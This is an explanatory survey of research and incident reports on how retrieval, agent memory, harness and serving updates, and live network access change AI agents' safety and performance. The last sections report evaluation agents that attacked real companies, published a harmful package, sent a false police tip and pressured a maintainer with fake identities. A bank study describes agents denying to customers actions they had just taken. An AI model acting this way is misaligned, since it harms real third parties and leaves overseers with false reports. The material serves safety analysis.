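An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when supplied with safe documents, and found two patterns. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose. For example, one model received a document about police tracking vehicles by GPS and wrote advice on using GPS to escape pursuit. In other cases the model ignored the instruction to use only the documents and added harmful details it had learned in training.

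The researchers suspect that safety training does not carry over to answering from retrieved documents. That training mostly teaches a model to refuse harmful questions asked on their own. With retrieval, the model's task is to summarize sources, and relevant sources may make the topic look acceptable. Once the model begins to answer, it draws on all its knowledge in order to be helpful. The researchers leave testing this explanation to later work. Even one document changed the models' behavior, and more documents tended to raise the share of unsafe answers.

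Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed, so the effect depends heavily on the model. Gemma-7B also looked stable, but that was because it was bad at using documents. It refused 22% of harmless questions even though the paragraphs it was given contained the answer. All eleven models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may hold up better.

The same study also shows that safety test results depend closely on which documents are retrieved. The researchers used software to search for odd strings of text that, added to a harmful question, would make a model answer it. Strings that worked without retrieval mostly failed with it. Strings tuned to one set of documents worked less well once they became part of the search query and brought up other documents. A team that tests with this year's documents may therefore miss weaknesses that appear with next year's, and some of the weaknesses it finds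 may disappear.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated two things that An and colleagues had left mixed together, the topic of the documents and whether they contain the harmful answer. They used 346 harmful questions that can be answered from Wikipedia and posed each one in four conditions:

- **No documents.** The model relies on what it learned in training.
- **Oracle.** The context includes an article that contains the answer.
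- **On-topic.** The articles concern the same subject, but a check by another model found no answer in them.
- **Random.** The articles are about harmless subjects such as bird migration or botanical gardens.

The table shows how often each model gave the harmful content the question asked for.

| Model | No documents | Oracle | On-topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
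| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Indira Saravanan and Fraser also had three safety classifiers vote on whether each answer was harmful, and the votes only partly supported the earlier result. On-topic documents without the answer clearly raised the share of harmful answers from Qwen and raised it slightly for Phi. For Gemma, Llama and Ministral, the share was about the same as without documents, or lower. In one case, Qwen wrote that the documents lacked the information and then described how to carry out the attack anyway.

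The results may differ partly because the teams sorted their documents differently. An and colleagues counted a document as unsafe only if both of their judge models rated it unsafe, so some of their safe sets may have contained useful harmful details. The two teams also used different models and questions. Neither result is very precise. In the newer study, the three classifiers agreed only moderately, and the researchers ran each condition once, on fairly small open models.

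Every model was safest with random documents, so the length of the context cannot be the sole cause. But many of the refusals in this condition were statements that the documents did not contain the answer, and these refusals would end once somebody added a document that did.

Switching from on-topic to oracle documents gives the best evidence here on how a change of content affects safety, because the weights, questions and instructions stay the same. With this change, the share of Llama's answers that contained the harmful content rose from 4% to 41%. But this was a laboratory test, in which the researchers gave the model an article chosen because it contained the answer. In a real collection, a new article matters only if the search finds it. None of these studies follows one system while its operators add and remove documents over months, or reports how often an ordinary update changes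 what a system refuses.

### Pages that strangers control

An agent that searches the open web reads pages written by strangers and selected by a search engine. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared the same five models with no retrieval, with Wikipedia search and with open web search. It tested two open-web agents, one built on the same software as the Wikipedia agent.

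| Average refusal rate, five models | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web, same software | Web, other software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First benchmark of harmful requests | 97% | 80% | 78% | 83% |
| Second benchmark | 84% | 63% | 61% | 60% |

Almost all of the drop came from adding search. Moving from Wikipedia to the whole web made little further difference on average, although Yu and colleagues describe safety as declining when access widens. The agents also run inside a new harness that adds its own instructions, so some of the drop may come from the harness rather than the documents.

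Yu and colleagues conclude that the presence of retrieved text matters more than what it contains. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, found that the content does matter. They collected 1,405 real web pages on 320 harmful requests and rated each page from actively discouraging the behavior to directly enabling it. Every model read the same saved copies. A judge model scored the responses from 1, a safe refusal, to 5, full compliance. The averages for eight open models were:

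| What the model read | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.80 |
| Page that discourages the behavior | 2.25 |
| Neutral page on the subject | 2.71 |
| Page that enables the behavior | 2.91 |
| Page on an unrelated subject | 1.72 |

Even pages that warned against the behavior made the models more compliant, while unrelated pages had almost no effect. This may explain why Yu and colleagues saw so little difference between Wikipedia and the web, since an agent that searches for a harmful subject will find pages about it in both. Nawal and colleagues suggest that any page on the subject prompts the model to draw on related knowledge it already has. For instance, after reading a safety page for fire wardens, Qwen2.5-14B wrote a bomb threat that it had refused to write without the page. When the researchers masked the subject's key terms in such pages, the models refused again.

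The scores of closed models from large developers changed much less. Warning pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model by less than 0.1, but those of two Gemini models by 0.4 and 0.6. The pages that discourage a behavior are separate from those that enable it, so differences in length or source may explain part of the gap. If the gap comes from the content, editing a warning into instructions could make an agent more compliant, and adding a warning to a page might not make the page safe.

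Nawal and colleagues worked from saved copies, deliberately leaving out changes to the live web. A direct test would be to ask a chatbot the same questions before and after a particular page appeared, but none of the studies described here does that. With a commercial chatbot, the result would be hard to interpret. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that companies reveal little about how often they update their models, so a different answer in June than in March could come from the new page, a new model or both. Researchers could remove most of this doubt by saving the old page and showing the chatbot both versions on the same day.

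The experiment with the growing index had a similar problem on a smaller scale, because its model ran on a service that could have changed during the tests. The researchers varied the order in which they tested the states so that any drift in the service would affect them all about equally.

### Memory as a collection the agent writes

Many agents keep notes about their users and retrieve those notes in later sessions. The notes work much like a collection of documents, except that the system writes the entries itself as people use it, so the collection changes without anyone editing it. After a customer has chatted with an agent for a month, the agent has a different context than it had on the first day.

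*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether notes about a user's private life affect how an agent does its work. In one scenario, the agent has to merge a large product catalog using a tool that offers a quick check or a comprehensive one. The agent's memory contains the unrelated fact that the user likes to skim novels, which can lead it to pick the quick check.

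The researchers wrote 105 such scenarios in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. Each came with five or six memories that reflect one trait, such as impatience or thrift, and an equal number of neutral ones of similar length and detail. Some settings of each tool are critical, meaning that a poor value could harm performance, security or compliance with the law. The degradation rate is the share of these settings that change from the value chosen with no memory to a worse one:

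$$r = \frac{\text{critical settings that got worse}}{\text{all critical settings}}$$

If a tool has four critical settings and the agent worsens three of them, *r* is 0.75. Any extra text in the context might disturb an agent a little, so the researchers subtracted the rate with neutral memories from the rate with biased ones:

$$\Delta = r_{\text{biased}} - r_{\text{neutral}}$$

Across eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories and from 0.38 to 0.83 with biased ones. The excess $\Delta$ ranged from 0.33 to 0.78. Even a small share of biased memories among neutral ones could produce nearly the full effect.

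These numbers are a worst case. For each scenario, a language model rewrote the memories over up to four rounds to cause as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2, and the researchers kept the most effective version. Some memories therefore share words with the tool's options, such as "quick". When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove this overlap, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% in GPT-5.4. Ordinary memories would probably cause less drift, though the experiment doesn't show how much less.

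Dabas and colleagues also tried three common memory programs that choose what to store automatically, and the drift persisted. The programs often dropped the setting in which a user had expressed a preference and saved it as a general rule, so a remark about reading novels could come back as a preference for speed in everything. The model then had no information showing that the preference didn't apply.

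The problem also affects real tools. The researchers scanned 6,062 of them and flagged 608 whose settings seemed open to this kind of drift. Using memories tuned in the same way, they caused drift in 42 of the 50 flagged tools they tested and 3 of 50 others. In one example, an agent created a project on the code-hosting site GitLab as public when it should have been private, exposing code subject to US health-privacy law.

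The researchers also tried telling the model to ignore irrelevant memories and filtering those memories out, but neither fully solved the problem. The cause is harder to delete than a bad web page because each original remark may be true and harmless, and the stored note can look like an ordinary preference until the agent applies it to the wrong task.

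## What happens when the software around the model is updated?

The harness and the serving stack are two layers of software between a model's weights and the person using it. The serving stack is the set of servers, compilers and sampling settings that turn weights and context into text. Developers update both layers, often without telling the companies and people who depend on the model.

A harness update mostly changes what the model reads, much as editing a tool description or policy document does. A serving update changes the calculation, so an answer can change even if the context is identical.

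### How serving software picks a word

Once the model has given every possible next token a probability, the serving software decides which tokens it may draw from. A common rule, called top-p sampling, ranks the tokens and keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. If *S* is the set it keeps, the chance of drawing token *i* from that set is

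$$P'(i) = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j}$$

Suppose a shop's agent has written "Your refund is", and the model gives "approved" a probability of 0.90, "pending" 0.06, "denied" 0.03 and all other words 0.01 in total. With a threshold of 0.99, the software keeps the first three words and draws "approved" about 91% of the time. If a fault removes "approved" from the ranked list, "pending" becomes the most likely word and "denied" the next, although the weights are unchanged and the model still gives "approved" a probability of 0.90.

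### Serving faults at Anthropic in 2025

A fault of this kind affected Claude in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a month of complaints about worse answers to three separate faults. Claude runs on three kinds of chip (Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium), and customers reach it through Anthropic's own service or through Amazon's and Google's clouds, so a fault could affect some customers but not others using the same model.

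The first fault, which began on August 5, mistakenly sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a planned version with a context window of a million tokens. It affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change unintentionally sent more short requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user whose first request went to the wrong server would probably have the next one sent there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The misrouted share peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

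The second fault began on August 25 with a wrong setting on the TPU servers. A speed optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some answers to English questions had Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for a few days, and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The third fault sometimes removed the most probable token from the list of candidates. The TPU servers calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code for the chip, moved some steps to 32 bits for speed, so two steps could rank different tokens first. Anthropic had noticed the missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, engineers rewrote the sampling code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer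 needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens.

That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and believes it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It rolled back the change and switched to an exact method. The fix also changed sampling slightly, and Anthropic told customers that in rare cases they might benefit from adjusting their top-p threshold.

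Before releasing such changes, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and tried the new version on a small group of users. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that went wrong. Users noticed the problem before the tests detected it, but their reports were confusing because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic has since begun building evaluations that distinguish working from broken versions more reliably, and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

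The postmortem covers the quality of answers and gives no figures on whether Claude refused fewer harmful requests during those weeks. A sampler that drops the most probable token could in principle replace the first word of a refusal. Because the faults varied with hardware, load and time, a safety test on an unaffected server would not have detected such a change.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

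The harness caused the next round of complaints. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026 and also affected two related products. The company confirmed that its serving layer had not changed the results this time.

| Date | Change | Effect | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Faster replies, but users found the agent less intelligent | April 7 |
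| March 26 | Old reasoning deleted from sessions idle for over an hour | A bug kept deleting it on every later turn | April 10 |
| April 16 | New instruction to keep text short | Worse coding | April 20 |

The first change was a deliberate trade-off. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen, and Anthropic's tests had shown only slightly lower intelligence at medium effort. Anthropic added several notices telling users they could switch back, but most kept the medium default. An operator who had tested Claude Code at high effort in February and never changed the setting would have been running it at medium effort by mid-March.

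The second change was meant to save money. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so on each turn the model has a record of why it made its earlier edits and tool calls. Engineers intended to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after a long break. A bug instead made the harness keep only the most recent block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working with less and less of a record of why it had made its choices. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also prevented the servers from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

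That change passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and Anthropic's own staff used it without catching the bug. The bug appeared only in stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, so engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

The third change added an instruction to the system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100. Engineers had tested it for several weeks without seeing a decline. They then ran a wider set of evaluations while removing lines of the prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A small drop on one test among many could be chance, but that is less likely when it appears in two models. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations, separately for each model, on every change to this prompt.

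Anthropic's account is useful evidence because it describes updates that real users received. It is weaker evidence of how much harm they did, because the three changes reached different users at different times and Anthropic published no before-and-after measurements apart from the 3% figure.

### Thirty-five releases of one harness

Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) noticed that programmers often report a decline after an update to a coding agent and usually blame the model. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, they measured the effect of updates by testing 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's harness, with the same model. They ran the model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on their own server with one version of the serving software, which ruled out the kind of fault that had affected Claude.

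Each release had two attempts at each of 50 real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. An attempt succeeded if the agent's patch passed all the project's tests.

- **Bugs solved.** Releases solved between 23% and 39%, with an average of 30.5% and no significant upward trend. One of the earliest releases had the highest score.
- **Patches submitted.** The agent produced a patch in 52% to 94% of tasks, depending on the release. Updates therefore changed how readily it attempted a fix much more than how often it succeeded.
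- **Cost.** The first nine releases used about 391,000 tokens per task on average, and the latest about 668,000.

Token use grew because the opening prompt became about 8% longer and the agent took about 18% more turns. The two increases compound because the harness resends the whole conversation on every turn. One release, published a day after its predecessor, solved the same 26% of bugs but used 52% more tokens. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how tool results appear to the model. All the changes that the researchers linked to declines had passed the project's automated checks, because those checks test whether the code runs, not how the agent behaves with it.

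Probably only part of the 16-point range in scores between releases reflects real differences. Two runs of the same release agreed on 87.7% of tasks, and by a rough calculation, the disagreement on the rest would spread the scores of 35 identical releases over about ten percentage points. The researchers therefore go a little too far when they conclude from the 87.7% agreement that the ups and downs come from the releases themselves. The rise in cost is much too steady to be chance.

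Alibaba released about ten versions of Qwen Code per week, counting trial versions, and the developers of a rival harness, OpenCode, released eighteen. Microsoft's code editor VS Code, an older and more conventional product, had fewer than one release per week. Most coding agents update themselves or press their users to upgrade. If a company spent a month testing an agent built on Qwen Code, about forty newer versions could appear in that time.

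Changes to the component that communicates with the model and the one that manages its context most often coincided with worse results. Changes to the security components seemed safe or neutral as measured by the number of bugs solved, tokens used and tools called. The researchers did not test whether any release made the agent more willing to do something harmful.

### Comparing two harnesses and observing an update

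Most research on harnesses compares different products instead of successive versions of one. Such comparisons show how much a model's behavior can vary while its weights stay fixed, but they are a poor guide to how much a typical update changes behavior. Two products differ in their prompts, tools, context handling and stopping rules, while most updates change only some of these. One product may also suit the model better. Ben Sghaier and colleagues note that developers reportedly train some models for use with particular harnesses.

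Comparing one harness before and after an update shows the effect of a change that operators received. But in live use, other things change in the same week, as the overlapping faults at Anthropic show, and random variation between runs can hide the effect of a small update. Researchers can avoid much of this by changing a single part of a harness and keeping everything else the same.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) came close to this design by comparing two configurations of one coding harness. The first gave the model the full conversation in order. The second kept the same record but shortened older tool results as the context filled up, and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With a small context window of 20,480 tokens, the first configuration completely solved 43 of 169 tasks and the second 72. The second configuration also helped three other models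 without any adjustment. With a wide window, the two configurations scored about the same on two of the three benchmarks.

An update to context handling might therefore make no difference in a test on short tasks but a large difference on long ones. However, the configurations differ in two respects, so the result does not separate the benefit of shortening from the benefit of stepping in.

### One model's scores under several harnesses

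Some comparisons between products show large differences. In the scores that Zhang and colleagues collected from a public leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 solves 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark, under a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% under Claude Code. The six leading models on that leaderboard differ by only 4.9 points when all use SEAL, about half the difference the harness makes for Opus. A buyer who compared one model's score under SEAL with another's under Claude Code could easily choose the weaker model.

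*When Agents Fail* (2026) reports even wider gaps on a benchmark called LOCA-Bench. The table shows three open models' scores under four harnesses.

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7 | 8.3 | 27.7 | 34.3 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 20.7 | 31.0 | 29.0 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 8.7 | 21.0 | 15.0 | 36.3 |

All three models did best under Codex and worst under DeepAgents. OpenCode and Pi changed places depending on the model.

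Zhang and colleagues draw a strong conclusion from evidence of this kind. They split the variation in scores across models *M* and harnesses *H* into three parts:

$$\text{Var}(B) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_M[\mathbb{E}_H B]}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}_H[\mathbb{E}_M B]}_{\text{harness}} + \text{interaction}$$

*B* is the benchmark score. The first term measures how much models differ after averaging over harnesses, and the second how much harnesses differ after averaging over models. The interaction is large if a harness that helps one model hurts another. Zhang and colleagues argue that for long tasks and models of similar strength, the last two terms together are larger than the first. They say an experiment that tests every model under every harness would refute this claim if it found that the model matters more.

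*ShellBench* (2026) reports an experiment of that kind, with eleven models and five harnesses. The choice of model explained 95.7% of the variation in scores, the harness 0.36% and the interaction between them 4.0%. Much of the model's share comes from including very small models, which do badly under any harness. Among the five best models, the choice of model still explained 65.6% and the harness 16.5%. ShellBench consists of everyday tasks, so Zhang and colleagues could reply that the tasks are too short to test their claim. Still, the result makes it hard to say that the harness usually matters more than the model.

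Operators, however, typically keep one model for months while its harness changes, so the spread within a single model is more useful to them than these percentages. Among the five best models in ShellBench, the gap between a model's best and worst harness was typically about ten points, compared with about fifteen between the best and worst of those models under a single harness.

### Studies that found little difference in success

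Several studies found that the harness changed the cost of a task far more than the chance of completing it. *Same model, 5x the bill, depending on the harness* (Fuentes Leone, 2026) summarizes the best-known study, in which researchers at the Sky Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, tested 21 pairings of models with Claude Code, Codex or Pi, a minimal open-source harness. Success rates barely changed, but costs differed up to fivefold. Claude Fable 5 passed about 97% of the tasks with all three harnesses but cost twice as much with Claude Code as with Pi, partly because Claude Code's first request to the model contains ten times as much text.

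A score of 97% leaves little room for one harness to do better than another, so this example can't show whether they would differ on harder tasks. Tests with lower scores also found little difference in success rates. The Belgian research institute imec ran the same three harnesses with two models on 64 coding tasks, and the number solved ranged only from 28 to 33. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), pass rates differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 points, which is within the noise of a 50-task test, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of 40. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) found that each success cost 5 to 30 times more under Claude Code than under Pi at similar success rates. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) measured a smaller gap, with Claude Code and Codex costing about twice as much as basic harnesses.

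These results agree with those of Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who also found that successive releases cost more without solving more. They also fit Lewis's result with a wide context window. Harnesses seem to make the least difference to success when the model is strong enough for the task and has plenty of room in its context. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a similar result from a test called Agents' Last Exam, where scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model and by 16.8 points across twelve models with the same harness.

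However, a model can have similar success rates under two harnesses and still succeed on different cases. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran a Qwen model on 570 cases under its maker's harness, Qwen Code, and under a general testing framework called Inspect. The model succeeded on 75 cases only under Qwen Code and on 59 only under Inspect, so the totals were close even though the results differed on 134 cases. Some of these differences must be random, because the researchers counted a case as a success if two of three attempts succeeded.

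The kind of failure can also change. On one group of cases, a GLM model running under its own harness, ZCode, acted too early 66% of the time and failed to act 1% of the time. Under Inspect, it acted too early 29% of the time and failed to act 37% of the time. The overall failure rate was almost the same, but the risks would be very different. A refund agent could lose money by paying before it checks the order, or leave a customer waiting by never paying.

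### Harnesses and safety scores

Most of these comparisons measure whether an agent completes its task. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether the harness affects safety scores. The study gave six leading models questions from four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The models answered either directly or through one of three harnesses:

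- **ReAct.** The model alternates between reasoning and acting in a loop.
- **Multi-agent.** Several copies of the model work on the answer together.
- **Map-reduce.** The harness splits the question into parts, gives each part to a separate worker and has a final model combine the results.

Across 60,112 scored answers, the first two each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points. Gringras had decided in advance that a change within two points was too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one extra bad answer for every 14 questions.

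The damage seems to come mostly from how map-reduce split the questions. Many of them were multiple choice, and the splitting step usually dropped the answer options. The workers then wrote free-form answers, which the final model had to match to the options it could see. Gringras also asked identical questions with and without answer options, and scores differed by about 5 to 20 points on three of the benchmarks in this comparison, in varying directions. Part of that gap comes from scoring, because software extracted the multiple-choice answers while a judge model graded the free-form ones. So the 7.3 points seem to come mostly from the harness changing what the model was asked, which isn't quite the same as making the model less safe.

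Individual models also differed widely from the averages. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer who had tested this harness only with Llama 4 would have wrongly expected it to improve Opus's score too. Across all models and benchmarks, the harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. But an operator can infer very little from that overall figure about one particular system.

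One weakness is that Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the six models under test. Leaving Opus out did not remove the harm caused by map-reduce, but Gringras calls for an independent team to repeat the study with software built using another model. The benchmarks also consist of questions and answers, so they do not show what the models would do with tools that can move money.

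### A bank's rules under five harnesses

Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested agents in a simulated bank with 13 tools for making changes, such as refunding a fee or blocking a card, and a 40-section manual based largely on EU law. Four open models each handled 156 customer cases under five harnesses, for a total of 3,120 conversations. The bank's tools carry out whatever the agent requests, including forbidden actions. A program scored each case from the log of actions and the messages sent.

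In the basic harness, the tool loop, the model has the manual in its context and calls one tool at a time. Three other harnesses each change one thing about it, in ways that resemble updates a real bank might make. One removes the manual from the context, so the agent has to search for the relevant section. Another adds eighty harmless notes about the customer's history. The third sends every action and message for approval to a reviewer, which is a second copy of the same model. In the fifth harness, the pipeline, the bank's software does all the lookups in advance and the model returns a list of actions.

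The table gives the share of cases in which the agent neither broke a rule nor failed to do something it should have done.

| Model | Pipeline | Tool loop | Policy by search | Long memory | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.5% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
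| Gemma 4 31B | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.3% |

The choice of harness changed Qwen's score by up to 11.5 points, enough to move it from first to last among the four models. For DeepSeek-V4.1, the harness made no detectable difference. Moving the manual into a search tool lowered Qwen's score by 7.6 points but raised that of the older DeepSeek model by 5.1. Huyut is cautious about this pattern because a formal test of whether harness effects differ between models gave *p* = 0.07, just short of the usual standard for significance.

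Adding the reviewer cut rule violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases without making the agent refuse more legitimate requests, but it increased input tokens to about 1.8 times the original number. An update that removed such a reviewer to save money would presumably raise violations. The long memory raised violations slightly, from 9.6% to 11.1%. When the agent had to search for the manual and found no relevant section, it broke a rule in 17.1% of cases, compared with 10.3% when it found one.

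No harness fixed mistakes with dates. Customers may withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days, and the models often miscounted the days. The reviewer made no difference here, probably because it miscounted in the same way.

In about a quarter of the cases with a violation, the agent also denied to the customer what it had just done. Typically it processed a withdrawal after the deadline, then replied that the deadline had passed and it could not help. This was most common in the pipeline, where the model writes its list of actions before its message to the customer. In several cases, the model corrected its date calculation halfway through the message, after it had already listed the withdrawal. Anyone who read only the conversation would have counted these cases as correct refusals. The rate is approximate because the customer's second message was scripted and assumed that the agent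 had refused, which may have prompted the denial.

The study tested moderate-sized open models with reasoning mode switched off, in a single invented bank. Huyut also cites conflicting results. One benchmark of coding agents found nearly the same rate of harmful violations under three harnesses, while another study found that the same model behaved differently in its maker's own harness than in a shared one. None of these safety studies follows one product through successive releases, as Ben Sghaier and colleagues did for coding. They therefore show that a harness can change how often an agent breaks rules, but not how often ordinary updates cause such a change.

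## What happens when an agent meets surroundings other than those it was tested in?

An agent's surroundings are the networks it can reach, the permissions it holds, and the other systems and agents it interacts with. Testers usually simulate these surroundings so that an untested agent can't, for example, move real money. When the company that runs the agent later connects it to live systems, the weights are the same, but the agent may behave differently, and the same behavior may have different consequences.

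### Behavior and consequences

Suppose testers connect the shop's refund agent to a simulated payment service. In 2 of every 100 cases the service is slow to reply, and the agent sends the refund again. No money moves, so the mistake costs nothing. On the live service, each duplicate costs the shop $50. The live service is also slower, and there the agent sends a duplicate in 3 of every 100 cases. The average loss per case, in dollars, is

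$$\underbrace{0.02 \times 50}_{\text{same behavior, real money}} + \underbrace{(0.03 - 0.02) \times 50}_{\text{changed behavior}} = 1.00 + 0.50 = 1.50$$

Two thirds of this loss would occur even if the agent behaved exactly as it did in the test. Testers would have found the problem by counting duplicate requests, but not by checking only the simulated shop's losses. The other 50 cents would be harder to foresee, because the simulation did not reproduce the live service's delays.

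In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), it filled in a form on a site about unsolved murders in Philadelphia and so sent the police a false tip. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Filling in the form on a saved copy of the page would have been harmless.

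Anthropic disclosed this case in October along with several others. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* describes two of them. In one, Haiku 4.5 was told to fill in a form without submitting it, but pressed the button because it wrongly expected a further confirmation page. In the other, a research model could not open the testers' copy of a government form, so it submitted the form on the real site. Anthropic judged the effects minor but suspended internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring worked.

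### Exercises on a network that was supposed to be sealed

In a capture-the-flag exercise, testers hide a piece of data on a simulated network and ask an agent to break in and find it. Developers use these exercises to measure how well a model could carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes how Claude models got into the systems of three real organizations during such exercises.

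Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But they did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises. Neither company noticed at the time. Anthropic discovered the problem only in late July, when it searched 141,006 earlier runs and found six in which a model had entered real systems. It later found a seventh, from January.

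In four of the runs, the invented target company had the same name as a real company with a website. This wouldn't have mattered on a sealed network, but the connection was open, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems.

At first, Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which seemed to have mistaken real systems for simulated ones. If so, the models did what the exercise required, and only the consequences were different. But Anthropic revised this view on September 9 after a closer analysis. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company and assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence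 that it was not. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward continuing the task, and that Anthropic should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what it wrote.

Operators usually want an agent to behave the same when something around it changes. For example, a reworded tool description should not lead it to search for fewer trains. But an agent that ends up attacking real people on a real network ought to stop. In these runs, the models' behavior may have changed too little.

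Shepparton News reports that OpenAI's agents also reached the internet because of a misconfiguration at Irregular. A developer that buys its test environments from a supplier depends on that supplier to configure them correctly.

### An evaluation with the internet switched on

The UK's AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download the tools they needed, and because a human attacker would have it too. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous requests and actions, to measure what the models could do without them. AISI did not expect the agents to use the connection to target real people.

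AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, covers 122 runs of a capture-the-flag exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

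| | Anthropic's exercises | AISI's exercise |
|---|---|---|
| What the testers assumed | The network was sealed | Agents would use the internet only to get tools |
| What was true | The internet was open by mistake | The internet was open on purpose, and some agents used it to target real people |
| What the agents were told | They were in a simulation without internet access | Nothing specific against using the open internet or deceiving people |
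| Developers' cyber safeguards | Off | Off |

AISI admits that some of its prompts contained an error that led agents to believe there was no solution within the rules, though some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed. It also says it judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider this quickly enough as models improved. That judgment went out of date because the models changed, while the surroundings stayed much the same.

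The agents also changed each other's surroundings. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these. Testers can reset a simulation between runs, but anything an agent leaves on the live internet is still there for the next one. The 122 runs were therefore not fully independent, so it is hard to treat 10 in 122 as a reliable rate.

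In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against treating these incidents as the same kind of failure, since Anthropic opened the connection by accident and AISI did so deliberately. In his view, both lacked monitoring. AISI did have general security monitoring, which raised the alarm on July 28, three days after the behavior began, but it had none designed to watch the agents as they worked.

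### What a matched comparison would need

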